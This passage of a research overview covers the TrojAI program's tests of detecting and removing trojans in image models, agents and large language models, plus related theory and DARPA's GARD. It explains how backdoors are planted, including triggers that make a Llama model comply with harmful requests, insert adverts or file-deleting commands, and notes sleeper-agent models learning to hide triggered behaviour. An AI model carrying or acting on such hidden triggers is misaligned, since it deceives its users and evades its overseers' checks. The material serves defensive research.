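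The effect of model size is hard to isolate. ICSI's researchers warned that larger models yield more features, which require more training examples, and that trojans may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others. Size also does not explain the differences between rounds. The question-answering models of August 2023 were the largest in the table, yet both methods scored at least 0.95 on them. Their common pretrained starting point seems to have mattered more than their size.

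### ODSCAN: trigger inversion for boxes

Purdue's ODSCAN did much better on the 2023 object detectors, with an AUC of 0.93. Searching for a trigger in an object detector is difficult because the model produces thousands of candidate boxes for each image. SSD, a common architecture, calculates a label and a confidence for 8,732 boxes, then discards those with low confidence and those that overlap a higher-confidence box with the same label, which leaves about eight. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which boxes remain, so the final output doesn't show which changes bring the search closer to a trigger. ODSCAN therefore works with the candidate boxes before the model discards any.

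The next problem is that the attacker could put the trigger anywhere and move a box anywhere. An image of 300 × 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes. Cheng and colleagues simplified the search by treating the background as one more class of object. All four effects then become changes of label:

| Effect | Equivalent change of label |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | One object class to another |
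| Deleted box | Object to background |
| Added box | Background to object |
| Moved box | Object to background in the old place, and background to object in the new one |

They also assumed that a trigger has to be near the object it affects, because a patch that worked from far away would need such heavy poisoning that simpler checks would expose it.

ODSCAN decides which labels to search by pasting random patches on or near objects and recording how much the model's scores for other classes rise. It keeps the five most promising pairs of victim and target class. For each pair, it optimises a patch to push all the relevant candidate boxes towards the target class at once. This rarely produces a working trigger because most of the boxes will never change, but the target-class score rises somewhat for a few.

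ODSCAN then multiplies each box's error by the model's current confidence in the target class for that box. Suppose one box has reached a confidence of 0.4 and 100 others are at 0.00001. With cross-entropy as the error, the first box contributes 0.92 to the total and the others together contribute about 1,150. After the multiplication, the first box contributes 0.37 and the others about 0.01, so the search concentrates on the box that the trigger can affect.

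The evaluators had trained some trojans to respond only to a precise shape, so an approximate patch might not work. ODSCAN restricts the patch to a polygon with four adjustable sides, which can become a triangle. It reports a trojan only if the patch works on at least 60% of images and the model's confidence in the result is at least 0.8. The confidence threshold helps exclude natural trojans, since Cheng and colleagues found that patches for clean models could work more than half the time but usually produced lower confidence.

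### How well ODSCAN worked

In the 2022 round, detectors had ten minutes per model. Several older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed about 50 hours because they had so many boxes and labels to search. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds and scored 0.951, just behind the winner's 0.963. In 2023 it took 431 seconds per model and scored 0.926, while the next-best team scored 0.763. It was the only entry to meet that round's cross-entropy target. It correctly classified 95% of the published models from both rounds, compared with 56–62% for four older scanners that the Purdue group had adapted for the task.

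Cheng and colleagues suspected that the 2022 winner had relied partly on a classifier trained on labelled models. They took the drop in the best rival score, from 0.963 to 0.763, as evidence that this approach breaks down on more varied models. The final report does not support that comparison. It identifies the 2022 winner as a customised version of ODSCAN from the same group, and the 0.763 closely matches the score of an SRI entry that analysed how triggered inputs changed the models' labels. The linear method's results are better evidence for the same conclusion because they compare one method across both rounds.

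The Purdue group also published a related scanner. *Django* (Shen and Cheng, 2023) tested it on 168 object detectors and reported up to 38% better accuracy than six alternatives.

ODSCAN did much worse in later tests by other researchers. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) introduced a rival detector, DistScan, and compared the two. Against attacks that act on a whole scene, ODSCAN's accuracy was 50% in every setting, the same as guessing. On 360 further models, with trojans that added, relabelled or deleted boxes, its average AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.87 for DistScan. ODSCAN had detected these kinds of effect well in TrojAI, so its 0.93 may not carry over to models from other sources, although researchers often get weaker results from a competitor's method than its inventors do. *ODPure* (2026) objects that ODSCAN needs access to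 a model's internals, so customers who reach the model only through an online service cannot use it.

### Testing what an agent is sensitive to

SRI's detector for agents measured how much an agent's outputs change when its observations change slightly. It did not use the weights directly or search for the trigger. Suppose increasing the number for a lava square straight ahead by 0.1 lowers a clean agent's score for moving forward by 0.4. The sensitivity is −0.4/0.1 = −4, so lava ahead makes the agent less likely to move forward. A trojaned agent's sensitivity might be close to zero, because it has also earned rewards for entering lava.

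In many ordinary situations without a trigger, the detector calculates these sensitivities for the agent's possible actions and for its estimate of future reward. It also measures how undecided the agent is between actions. A neural network trained on known clean and trojaned agents then uses these results to classify the agent as clean or trojaned.

Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 on the LavaWorld agents of July 2023. Without retuning, the same detector scored 0.98 on the agents of the August round, where the lava was placed randomly and the trigger was a pattern of lava squares. Not needing retuning was useful because the August round started with a single example model (Majurski, 2023, *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*). The linear method scored only 0.89 on the August agents, even though its developers had trained it on 222 agents from that round.

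The sensitivity test probably transferred well because it measured whether the agent avoids lava, which is closely related to the harmful behaviour. But both rounds used small grids with the same goal and the same danger, and the trojans in both rewarded the agent for entering lava. A defender who did not know how a trojaned agent would misbehave would find it harder to choose situations in which to measure its sensitivity.

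## 2024: The first tests on large language models

A large language model generates text one token at a time, so a trojan can make it produce any text. The text classifiers of 2021 had only a few possible outputs, so a detector could run a separate search for each. With a language model, the defender does not know whether the hidden response is an insult, a false claim or a command that deletes a database.

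TrojAI began work on large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. It ran two detection rounds in 2024. Four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC in the April round, where the trojans produced a fixed string of words. In October, the trojans changed the meaning of an answer instead, and no detector reached an ROC-AUC of 0.6.

### A fixed phrase in reply to a fixed phrase

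The April models were copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that the evaluators had trained further on English text. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes the trojans as "call and response", meaning that a certain word or phrase is meant to make the model reply with a certain output. Half of the models had a trojan. The evaluators adjusted all the weights in half of the models and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in the rest. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, it might add two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total.

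At first, performers received only two training models, both trojaned, and NIST referred them to Hugging Face for clean ones. The training set later grew to 12 models, the same number as in the hidden test set. Detectors had 30 minutes to analyze each model.

The evaluators trained 209 models for this round, varying the learning rate, the share of poisoned text (1% or 2%) and the number of passes through the data (1 to 16). They included a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time and the model scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 0.25.

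This thorough training made the trojans easy to find. A language model learns to predict every token in its training text from the tokens before it. The poisoned texts contained the trigger as well as the response, so the models learned to predict both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". In ordinary writing, "mercury" might come before "poisoning" or "levels", but Reese and colleagues report that the trojaned model always continued it with "laboratory thermometer". A detector could therefore expose the trojan by giving the model one word and reading its continuation.

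### BAIT: searching for the response instead of the trigger

The trigger searches that had worked on classifiers did not work as well on large language models. *Neural Cleanse* and its successors choose a target label and look for an input that produces it, but with a language model both the input and the target are unknown. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the quantity being minimised fluctuates widely from step to step in language models, so the search does not converge.

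BAIT, from the Purdue group, ignores the trigger and searches for the response. It does so in four steps:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts that do not contain the trigger.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and add it to the end of every prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with that token.
3. Calculate the probability of each possible next token after each prompt, and average it over the prompts. Add the token with the highest average to all the prompts, and repeat.
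4. If the averages stay high from one token to the next, report the sequence as a hidden response. Otherwise, start again with another token from the vocabulary.

The averaging is what distinguishes a hidden response from an ordinary answer. Suppose the prompts ask how to boil an egg, what the capital of Peru is, and for a poem about snow. The hidden response is "Michael! He is the best!", which the Purdue group used in its tests. The probabilities of the next token might be:

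| Start of the answer | Next token | Egg | Peru | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | "capital" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| "Michael" | "!" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The model assigns a high probability to "The capital" only when the question is about Peru, but it assigns a high probability to "Michael!" after every prompt, even though none of the prompts relate to Michael.

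This works without the trigger because the model needs the trigger only to produce the first token of the response. In the poisoned texts, "He" came after both the trigger and "Michael!", and "Michael!" alone was enough to predict it. The Purdue group proved that, under certain assumptions about the training, the average probability of each later token stays above a calculable limit.

The method also makes the search much smaller. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses but only 32,000 possible first tokens.

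With a limited number of prompts, the averages are imprecise and the correct next token may not come first, so BAIT follows several of the most likely tokens at each step. It drops sequences with high entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is 0.13. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, the entropy is 2.30, which suggests that the model has not memorised what comes next.

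Ordinary set phrases might still cause false alarms, since a clean model may follow "Once" with "upon a time" after many different prompts. But its output should become less predictable after the phrase, because the rest of the story depends on the prompt.

### How well BAIT worked

BAIT scored 1.00 on both versions of the April round. The Purdue group developed it on the first version and got that score on the second at the first attempt, without any tuning. No other team submitted a detector for the second version until weeks later.

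The group also tested BAIT on a larger set of 125 models, about half of them trojaned. Twelve came from TrojAI, and the group fine-tuned another 110 from publicly available Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models. Many of the trojans needed two triggers at once, one in the user's message and one in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The remaining three were closed models from OpenAI, which the group poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples of which 10% contained the trigger. BAIT could scan these models without their weights because it needs only the probabilities of output tokens.

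BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger. One of the five was DBS, the same group's successful detector for text classifiers. The Purdue researchers had adapted the five methods to search for a trigger and a response together, and counted partial matches as successes because almost none of the searches recovered an exact response. The gap in AUC is strong evidence that searching for the response works better when the response is a fixed string. All the models the group made had responses of this kind, so the test did not cover responses whose wording varies.

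### SRI's memorisation score

SRI's detector also looked for memorised text. It splits a sequence of tokens into an opening x and a continuation y, and calculates

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) × log[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x, y) is the probability that the model produces the whole sequence, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of the two parts on their own. If the parts are unrelated, P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y), so the logarithm and the score are both zero.

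Suppose two sequences each have a probability of 0.0009. In the first, each part has a probability of 0.03, so the sequence is exactly as likely as it would be by chance (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009) and its score is 0. In the second, each part has a probability of only 0.001, so the sequence is 900 times as likely as it would be by chance and its score is 0.0009 × 6.8, or about 0.006. "Mercury" and "laboratory thermometer" are like the parts of the second sequence, because both are rare but almost always occur together in the trojaned model.

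P(y) is hard to calculate because it depends on every possible opening, so SRI estimated it from random samples. The detector generates many sequences, looks for the highest-scoring split in each, and reports a trojan if any score is suspiciously high.

The detector achieved an AUC of 1.00 in the April round, ranking every trojaned model above every clean one. Its cross-entropy was 0.28, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 76% every time, so its probabilities were cautious. Its scoring method slightly improved results on a benchmark for extracting training data from language models, which suggests that it measures memorisation in general. Clean models also memorise some texts, such as famous speeches and software licences, so a buyer would have to read a suspicious sequence before concluding that someone had tampered with the model.

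### What a perfect score on 12 models is worth

NIST states that half of the models had trojans, so the 12 test models should have included six trojaned and six clean ones. A detector that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six trojaned models above all six clean ones. The perfect scores were therefore very unlikely to be pure luck, but they are weak evidence of how often the detectors would make mistakes on other models.

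If a detector misses a share m of all trojaned models of this kind, its chance of catching six out of six is (1 − m)⁶:

| True miss rate | Chance of missing none of six |
|---|---|
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 39% | 5% |

Catching all six therefore rules out only miss rates above about 39%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation applies to false alarms, because there were also six clean models.

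The AUC is no more precise. If the scores for trojaned and clean models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 would score 1.0 on a test of this size about one time in five. The best detectors had reached an AUC of roughly 0.9 on image classifiers in 2020. Perfect scores from four teams are more convincing than a perfect score from one, but all four faced the same six trojans, and the leaderboard showed each team's best submission. BAIT's success is better evidence because it came on the first attempt.

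The evaluators normally analysed which model features made trojans harder to detect, but they did not do this for the April round because 12 models were too few to cover the 16 features that varied. NIST published the 12 hidden models in August 2025, so they can no longer serve as a blind test.

### Trojans that work less often

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested the detectors on models that the evaluators had left out of the round. From 40 of these, they picked 12 that still scored above 0.38 on MMLU but whose triggers each worked less than 95% of the time.

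Reese and colleagues tested these models with the four detectors that had perfect scores. They report that the results varied widely and that the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. The sample is again small, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss.

A weaker trojan is not always harder to detect. The same researchers repeated the test on the question-answering models of August 2023, using trojans that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas the round had required 0.75. The typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. Performance fell more for the language-model detectors, probably because they depended on near-certain completions, which a less thoroughly trained trojan may not produce.

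The position of the response in the poisoned text also mattered. In some models it came immediately after the trigger, and in others it could come anywhere later. The evaluators studied this with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal values. To build each probe, they averaged these values separately for inputs that activated the trojan and inputs that did not, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They could then classify a new input by how far its values lay in that direction.

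The probes recognised an active trojan with an average AUC of 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response was placed at random. In both cases the signal was usually present by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. A buyer could not use such a probe to check a model, since building one requires examples that contain the trigger. But the result suggests that a trojan leaves a weaker signal inside the model when the link between trigger and response is looser.

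### Triggers that change the meaning of an answer

The evaluators recognised that fixed responses had made the April round too easy, so they designed trojans for October whose responses varied. They used a Llama model to write altered versions of the answers in a public collection of instructions and answers. They then trained models to give the normal kind of answer to ordinary instructions and the altered kind when the instruction contained the trigger, which was still a fixed word or phrase.

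In one example, the model answers the user's question correctly and then adds an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The trojaned model wrote advertisements that were not in its training data, so it had learned the general behaviour rather than a set of texts. The evaluators also made trojaned versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for a separate study of attention. In these models, the word "thick" or "seriously" triggered a condescending tone.

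BAIT has no fixed response to find in such a model, because the advertisement changes with the question. The model might advertise a kitchen timer when asked about eggs and a travel agency when asked about Peru. After the words "If you need a", the probability of "timer" might be 0.9 for the egg question and close to zero for the other two. The average would then be about 0.3, the same as for the harmless answer "The capital" in the earlier example.

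*bi-GRPO* (2025) provides a direct test of this weakness, using a Llama 2 chat model trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "SUDO". The answers varied with the request, and BAIT classified the model as clean. This was only one model, but the failure is what one would expect from BAIT's design. According to *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT also missed trojans that were activated by a long enough input, although it raised no false alarms on the clean models in that test.

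The October round, llm-instruct-oct2024, had 11 training models and 136 test models. Reese and colleagues report that the detectors scored below 0.6 in ROC-AUC and above 1.0 in cross-entropy, but they do not list each team's scores. The Purdue group writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", though it gives scores only for the two versions of the April round.

This failure is better established than the earlier success because the test set was much larger. If half of the 136 models had trojans, a detector that guessed at random would have an AUC between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of tests. Scores below 0.6 are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing. The detectors' cross-entropy was also worse than if they had given every model a 0.5 probability of having a trojan, so they must have made many confident errors.

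The change of response is the most likely reason for the collapse, but it was not the only difference between the rounds. The October models learned to follow instructions, whereas the April models learned to continue text. In instruction training, developers often train the model to predict only the answer, not the user's message. If the evaluators did this, the models would not have memorised the trigger either, and SRI's method would also have lost its signal. Larger models are a less likely explanation, since the October files averaged 2.2 GB per model, compared with 12.7 GB in April. However, some October files may have contained only the extra LoRA weights.

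### Whether detection is obsolete

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores of April 2024 are consistent with this, because BAIT achieved them by abandoning the traditional approach. The five trigger searches in the Purdue group's comparison averaged 0.61 even though every response was a fixed string.

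A direct search is "infeasible" because of the computing time it requires. Testing each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens as a trigger in five prompts, with 200 tokens of output each time, would generate 32 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second, that would take about four and a half hours, but testing every pair of tokens would take 16 years. For trojans like those of October, the defender would also need a way to judge whether each answer's meaning had changed suspiciously.

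The final report also bases its conclusion on subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. TrojAI did not test these in either round, so the report relies on attacks published elsewhere for that part of its argument. It describes the program's work on language models as "only introductory" and leaves larger models, reasoning models and agents to future research.

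Trojans with a fixed response remain a realistic threat, so "obsolete" is too strong a word for them. The Purdue group's test responses included a command that deletes files and a link to a malicious website. An attacker cannot vary the wording of these freely, because a command must be exact to run and a link must lead to the right address.

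## 2024: From finding trojans to removing them

In 2024, TrojAI's detectors failed on language models. The program also ran two rounds that year on mitigation, which means weakening or removing a trojan while keeping the model useful. Reese and colleagues explain that discarding a valuable model because it contained a trojan was often impractical. Detectors also miss trojans, but an owner can avoid relying on detection by treating every model, provided the treatment does little harm to clean ones.

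Cryptographers had meanwhile given a more basic reason not to rely on detection.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a trojan in the model, then sells each customer instructions for changing a few digits of their application so that the model approves it.

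One formal definition describes a trojan as two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a nearly identical input on which the model gives a different answer. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

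Their first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. The company adds a component that checks whether the last digits of an application contain a valid signature for the rest, and changes the answer if they do. A tester who only submits applications would have to forge a signature to see any difference. But a tester who opens the network might find the component that checks signatures, and TrojAI's detectors could read the weights.

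The second construction is hard to detect even for a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, in which the first step multiplies the input by random numbers. The company trains the model normally on unaltered data but chooses random numbers that contain a hidden pattern. For the Fourier models, finding the pattern would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems that some modern encryption relies on. For the networks, it would be as hard as finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

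Both proofs assume that these problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The second also does not cover the deep networks and transformers in TrojAI's rounds, and it requires an attacker who controls the randomness used in training. TrojAI's evaluators mainly planted trojans by poisoning data, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably not produce undetectable trojans. So the theorem rules out a detector that works on every model, but it does not explain why detectors failed in October 2024.

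In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) showed why poisoning is a weaker tool. If the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

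Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, both the attack and the reconstruction of the rule succeeded. When the key made the rule equivalent to a hard lattice problem, neither did better than chance. However, the proof assumes the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which TrojAI's buyer does not have. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the trojan.

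### Removal without detection

An undetectable trojan may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20 = 57, 45 − 20 = 25, and then 57 + 25 = 82. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

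The same approach can bypass a trojan if the true answers follow a simple rule. Suppose flats cost exactly $2,000 per square metre, and a trojan makes a pricing model give a false price for a flat of 137 square metres. The owner can ask the model for the prices of flats of 187 and 50 square metres, then subtract to get the true price, $374,000 − $100,000 = $274,000. The attacker can corrupt the answer for 137 square metres, but corrupting the answers for most ordinary flats would make the model visibly inaccurate. The actual method chooses its questions so that each one, on its own, looks like a random ordinary input.

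Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such corrections work when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. These methods correct one answer at a time. Another produces a whole clean model, but it needs labels close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class of yes/no rules that includes shallow decision trees. None of the methods uses the model's weights.

The method guarantees that the corrected answers will be accurate on average, though not in every case, and essentially the same whether or not the model had a trojan. The main restriction is the assumption about the true labels, since nobody knows a formula of this kind for recognising a stop sign or answering a question. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

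### Fidelity

TrojAI scored mitigation by fidelity, the fraction of attack success removed multiplied by the fraction of normal performance kept:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a treatment lowers a trojan's ASR from 0.95 to 0.30 and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 0.90 to 0.86. The treatment has removed 0.65/0.95 = 0.684 of the attack and kept 0.86/0.90 = 0.956 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.684 × 0.956 = 0.65. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam they had also used to select models for the April 2024 round.

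Very different results can have the same fidelity score. Removing half of the attack without reducing accuracy gives a fidelity of 0.5, and so does removing all of it while halving the accuracy. A buyer worried about sabotage might accept the second model but not the first. Clean models have no attack to remove, so the evaluators set the first factor to 1 for them. This raises the average score considerably, as happened in the language-model round.

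### Rejecting inputs, cleaning inputs and correcting the model

Reese and colleagues divide mitigation methods into three families. One, sample rejection, withholds the model's output when an input seems to contain a trigger. Peraton's DUBIOUS, for example, alters an input in various ways and records how the model's outputs change. If the changes differ too much from those for known clean inputs, it rejects the input. Boston University's team instead switched off random neurons and ran the model several times, on the assumption that its confidence would vary less when a trigger was present.

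Input purification is meant to destroy the trigger before the model processes the input. The Boston team blurred images because triggers often have sharp edges that blurring weakens.

Model correction removes a trojan by changing the model's weights. A defender who has reconstructed the trigger by trigger inversion can remove the neurons that respond to it or train the model to ignore it. SEAM, a method from Peraton and Indiana University, does not need the trigger. It first retrains the model on clean data with random labels until the model loses both its normal ability and the trojan. It then restores the normal ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples, which contain no triggers and so do not teach the trojan again.

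The first two families leave the trojan in place and must process every input for as long as the model is in use. Correction produces an ordinary model that needs no such processing, but it can damage abilities the owner did not think to test.

### SRI's comparison with reference images

The June 2024 round tested mitigation on image classifiers, and NIST's test set contained 288 of them. SRI's entry, Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), was a separate network that worked alongside the classifier in three steps:

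1. Run 300 reference images through the classifier and record its activations, the internal values it calculates for each image.
2. Record the activations for the new image.
3. Compare the two sets, and either decide whether to reject the image or calculate corrected activations, from which the classifier produces its answer.

SRI trained this network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, half of them trojaned, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each. The network learned how a trigger typically changes activations relative to those for the reference images. It is designed so that the order of the neurons and of the reference images doesn't matter, which means that what it learns from one classifier can apply to another.

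| Method | ASR left | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the fidelity of the correcting version as 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. It did better than rejection because wrongly rejecting a clean image loses a correct answer, whereas the model usually still answers correctly after an unnecessary correction.

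The method was fairly tolerant of poor reference images. In separate tests on the September 2022 models, the correcting version left an ASR of 0.18 with ordinary reference images and 0.29 with images from a different domain. Replacing five of the 300 reference images with poisoned ones left an ASR of 0.26. The rejecting version classified 81% of inputs correctly with a single reference image, compared with 90% with 300.

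These are the best mitigation results in the program, but SRI had 144 trojaned classifiers to learn from, along with images containing their triggers. A buyer would have to create such a collection and hope the real attacker used a similar kind of trigger.

### The language-model round

Research teams had far less to learn from in the second round. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the training set contained one clean and one trojaned model, and the hidden test set contained 21 models. All were versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) or Gemma 2 (2 billion). The evaluators planted trojans with attack success rates of about 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Each entry had an hour of computing time per model and no access to the test prompts.

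*TeleLoRA* (Lin, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes SRI's entry, a small network that generates repairs for models it wasn't trained on. The network takes a model's activations on ordinary texts and outputs LoRA weights to add to that model. Lin and colleagues trained it on eight language models, using 1,000 pairs per model, each with a manipulated question and a clean answer. Only one of the eight had a known trojan. For the others, they used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, in place of triggers.

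The table gives the main results from the leaderboard.

| Entry | ASR left | MMLU, trojaned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SRI (TeleLoRA) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| NIST's example code | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Perspecta and Indiana | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| SRI and Stony Brook | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
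| PL-GIFT | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The best entry solved much less than half of the problem, despite its fidelity of 0.52. After its treatment, the trojans still worked about two times in three. If the evaluators used the three levels of ASR equally often, the average ASR before treatment was 0.75, so the entry reduced it by only about an eighth. The example code hardly reduced the ASR at all.

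The clean models raise the average scores. The MMLU averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans and nine were clean. A program that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on the 12 trojaned models and 1 on the nine clean ones, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43. If Perspecta's treatment lowered the clean models' MMLU scores by 2%, its average fidelity on the trojaned models was about 0.18.

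Scoring by MMLU also overstates how much performance a ruined model keeps. The last two entries in the table reduced the models to roughly the level of guessing, yet by the formula, a model that falls from 0.59 to 0.25 has kept 42% of its performance. The entry from SRI and Stony Brook reduced attack success the most, but its models could apparently no longer answer exam questions. Lin and colleagues describe TeleLoRA's remaining ASR as the best in its class, which is true only without these two entries.

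### Harm to clean models and leftover trojans

The mitigation methods in these rounds often harmed clean models. After pruning, clean image classifiers had an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.71 for trojaned ones. Clean language models treated with TeleLoRA scored 0.51 on MMLU, compared with 0.59 for those treated with the example code. If 20 of the 1,000 models in a repository have trojans, pruning them all would damage 980 clean models to weaken 20 trojans. Detection is therefore still needed unless the side effects of mitigation are very small.

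Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. The program's methods weakened trojans, but a defender cannot be sure they are gone, partly because measuring ASR requires the trigger. NIST had the triggers and could report that an ASR of 0.66 remained, but an owner who treats a model without knowing its trigger cannot tell 0.66 from zero. A drop in ASR for one known trigger also gives no information about a second one. In the sleeper-agent experiments, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

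Removing a trojan can have side effects even when the defender knows the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) subtracted a language model's average activations on ordinary prompts from those on triggered prompts. The difference was a direction that largely captured the trojan, and they edited the weights so that layers no longer produced output along it. But this direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the edit also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

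A layer with only two output values shows why. Suppose it produces (3, 4), the trojan's direction is (0, 1) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The refusal signal is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Deleting the trojan's part leaves (3, 0), and the refusal signal falls to 1.8. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, changes the output only at right angles to the refusal direction. It would produce (8.3, 0), which has no trojan component and still has a refusal signal of 5. In real models, NEEDLE protects four refusal directions in each layer it edits.

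NEEDLE achieved the lowest average attack success rate of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, and the models lost little ability or safety. For trojans that insert malicious code, the rate was 0%. They report that earlier defences, some of which need no trigger, do not remove trojans consistently across models and attacks. NEEDLE can be used only after someone has found the trigger, the task at which TrojAI's detectors had struggled most on language models.

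## 2019 to 2026: DARPA's GARD program and other defence-funded work

DARPA's GARD program, which ran at about the same time as TrojAI, funded work on finding doctored examples in training data, as one part of a much broader effort to protect AI models from deception. A developer who trains a model can search the data for such examples before relying on the model. TrojAI's researchers had to find or remove trojans without seeing the training data.

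### A program on deception of all kinds

In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA described an arms race that defenders were losing. Researchers would publish a defence against a particular attack, and others would soon find a way around it. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against whole categories of attack, and a test bed for comparing them. It planned for 48 months of work starting in December 2019. An organisation that won a contract to build defences could not also build the test bed.

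GARD covered any manipulation of a model's inputs that makes the model behave incorrectly, including digital noise added to a picture, stickers on a real street sign, and poisoned training data. It covered audio and video as well as images. Teams could choose to work on poisoning, on attacks against finished models, or on both. DARPA scheduled work on trojans for the second phase, which would begin after a year.

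DARPA excluded methods that only detect attacks from GARD, although detection was TrojAI's only original goal. In GARD's poisoning tests, the defender trains the model, and so can delete suspicious examples or change the training method. These defences cannot help the buyer in TrojAI's scenario, who has only the finished model.

### The targets

DARPA planned to judge each defence by four accuracy figures: N with no attack, P under attack with no defence, B under attack with an existing defence, and M under attack with the new defence. It combined them into two ratios:

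Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) = (M − P) ÷ (B − P)

Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.30. An existing defence raises it to 0.50 and a new one to 0.75. The new defence restores 0.45 of the lost 0.60, so its DFOM is 0.75. The existing defence restores only 0.20, so the DIBD is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. For images, the targets were a DFOM above 0.3 and a DIBD above 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third.

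The DIBD target for audio and video rose to 100 in the last phase. A defence can hardly restore more accuracy than the attack removed, so a ratio of 100 is possible only if the existing defence restores less than 1% of the loss. Meeting the target therefore depended heavily on how bad the existing defence was.

### How Armory runs a poisoning test

DARPA released GARD's tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Bruce Draper, by then the program manager, compared this to cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a system has improved the technology. The main tools were Armory, a test bed from the contractor Two Six Technologies, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started before GARD. ART supplies most of the attack code, and Armory runs repeatable experiments and records the scores. Google contributed defences with known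 flaws for researchers to practise breaking.

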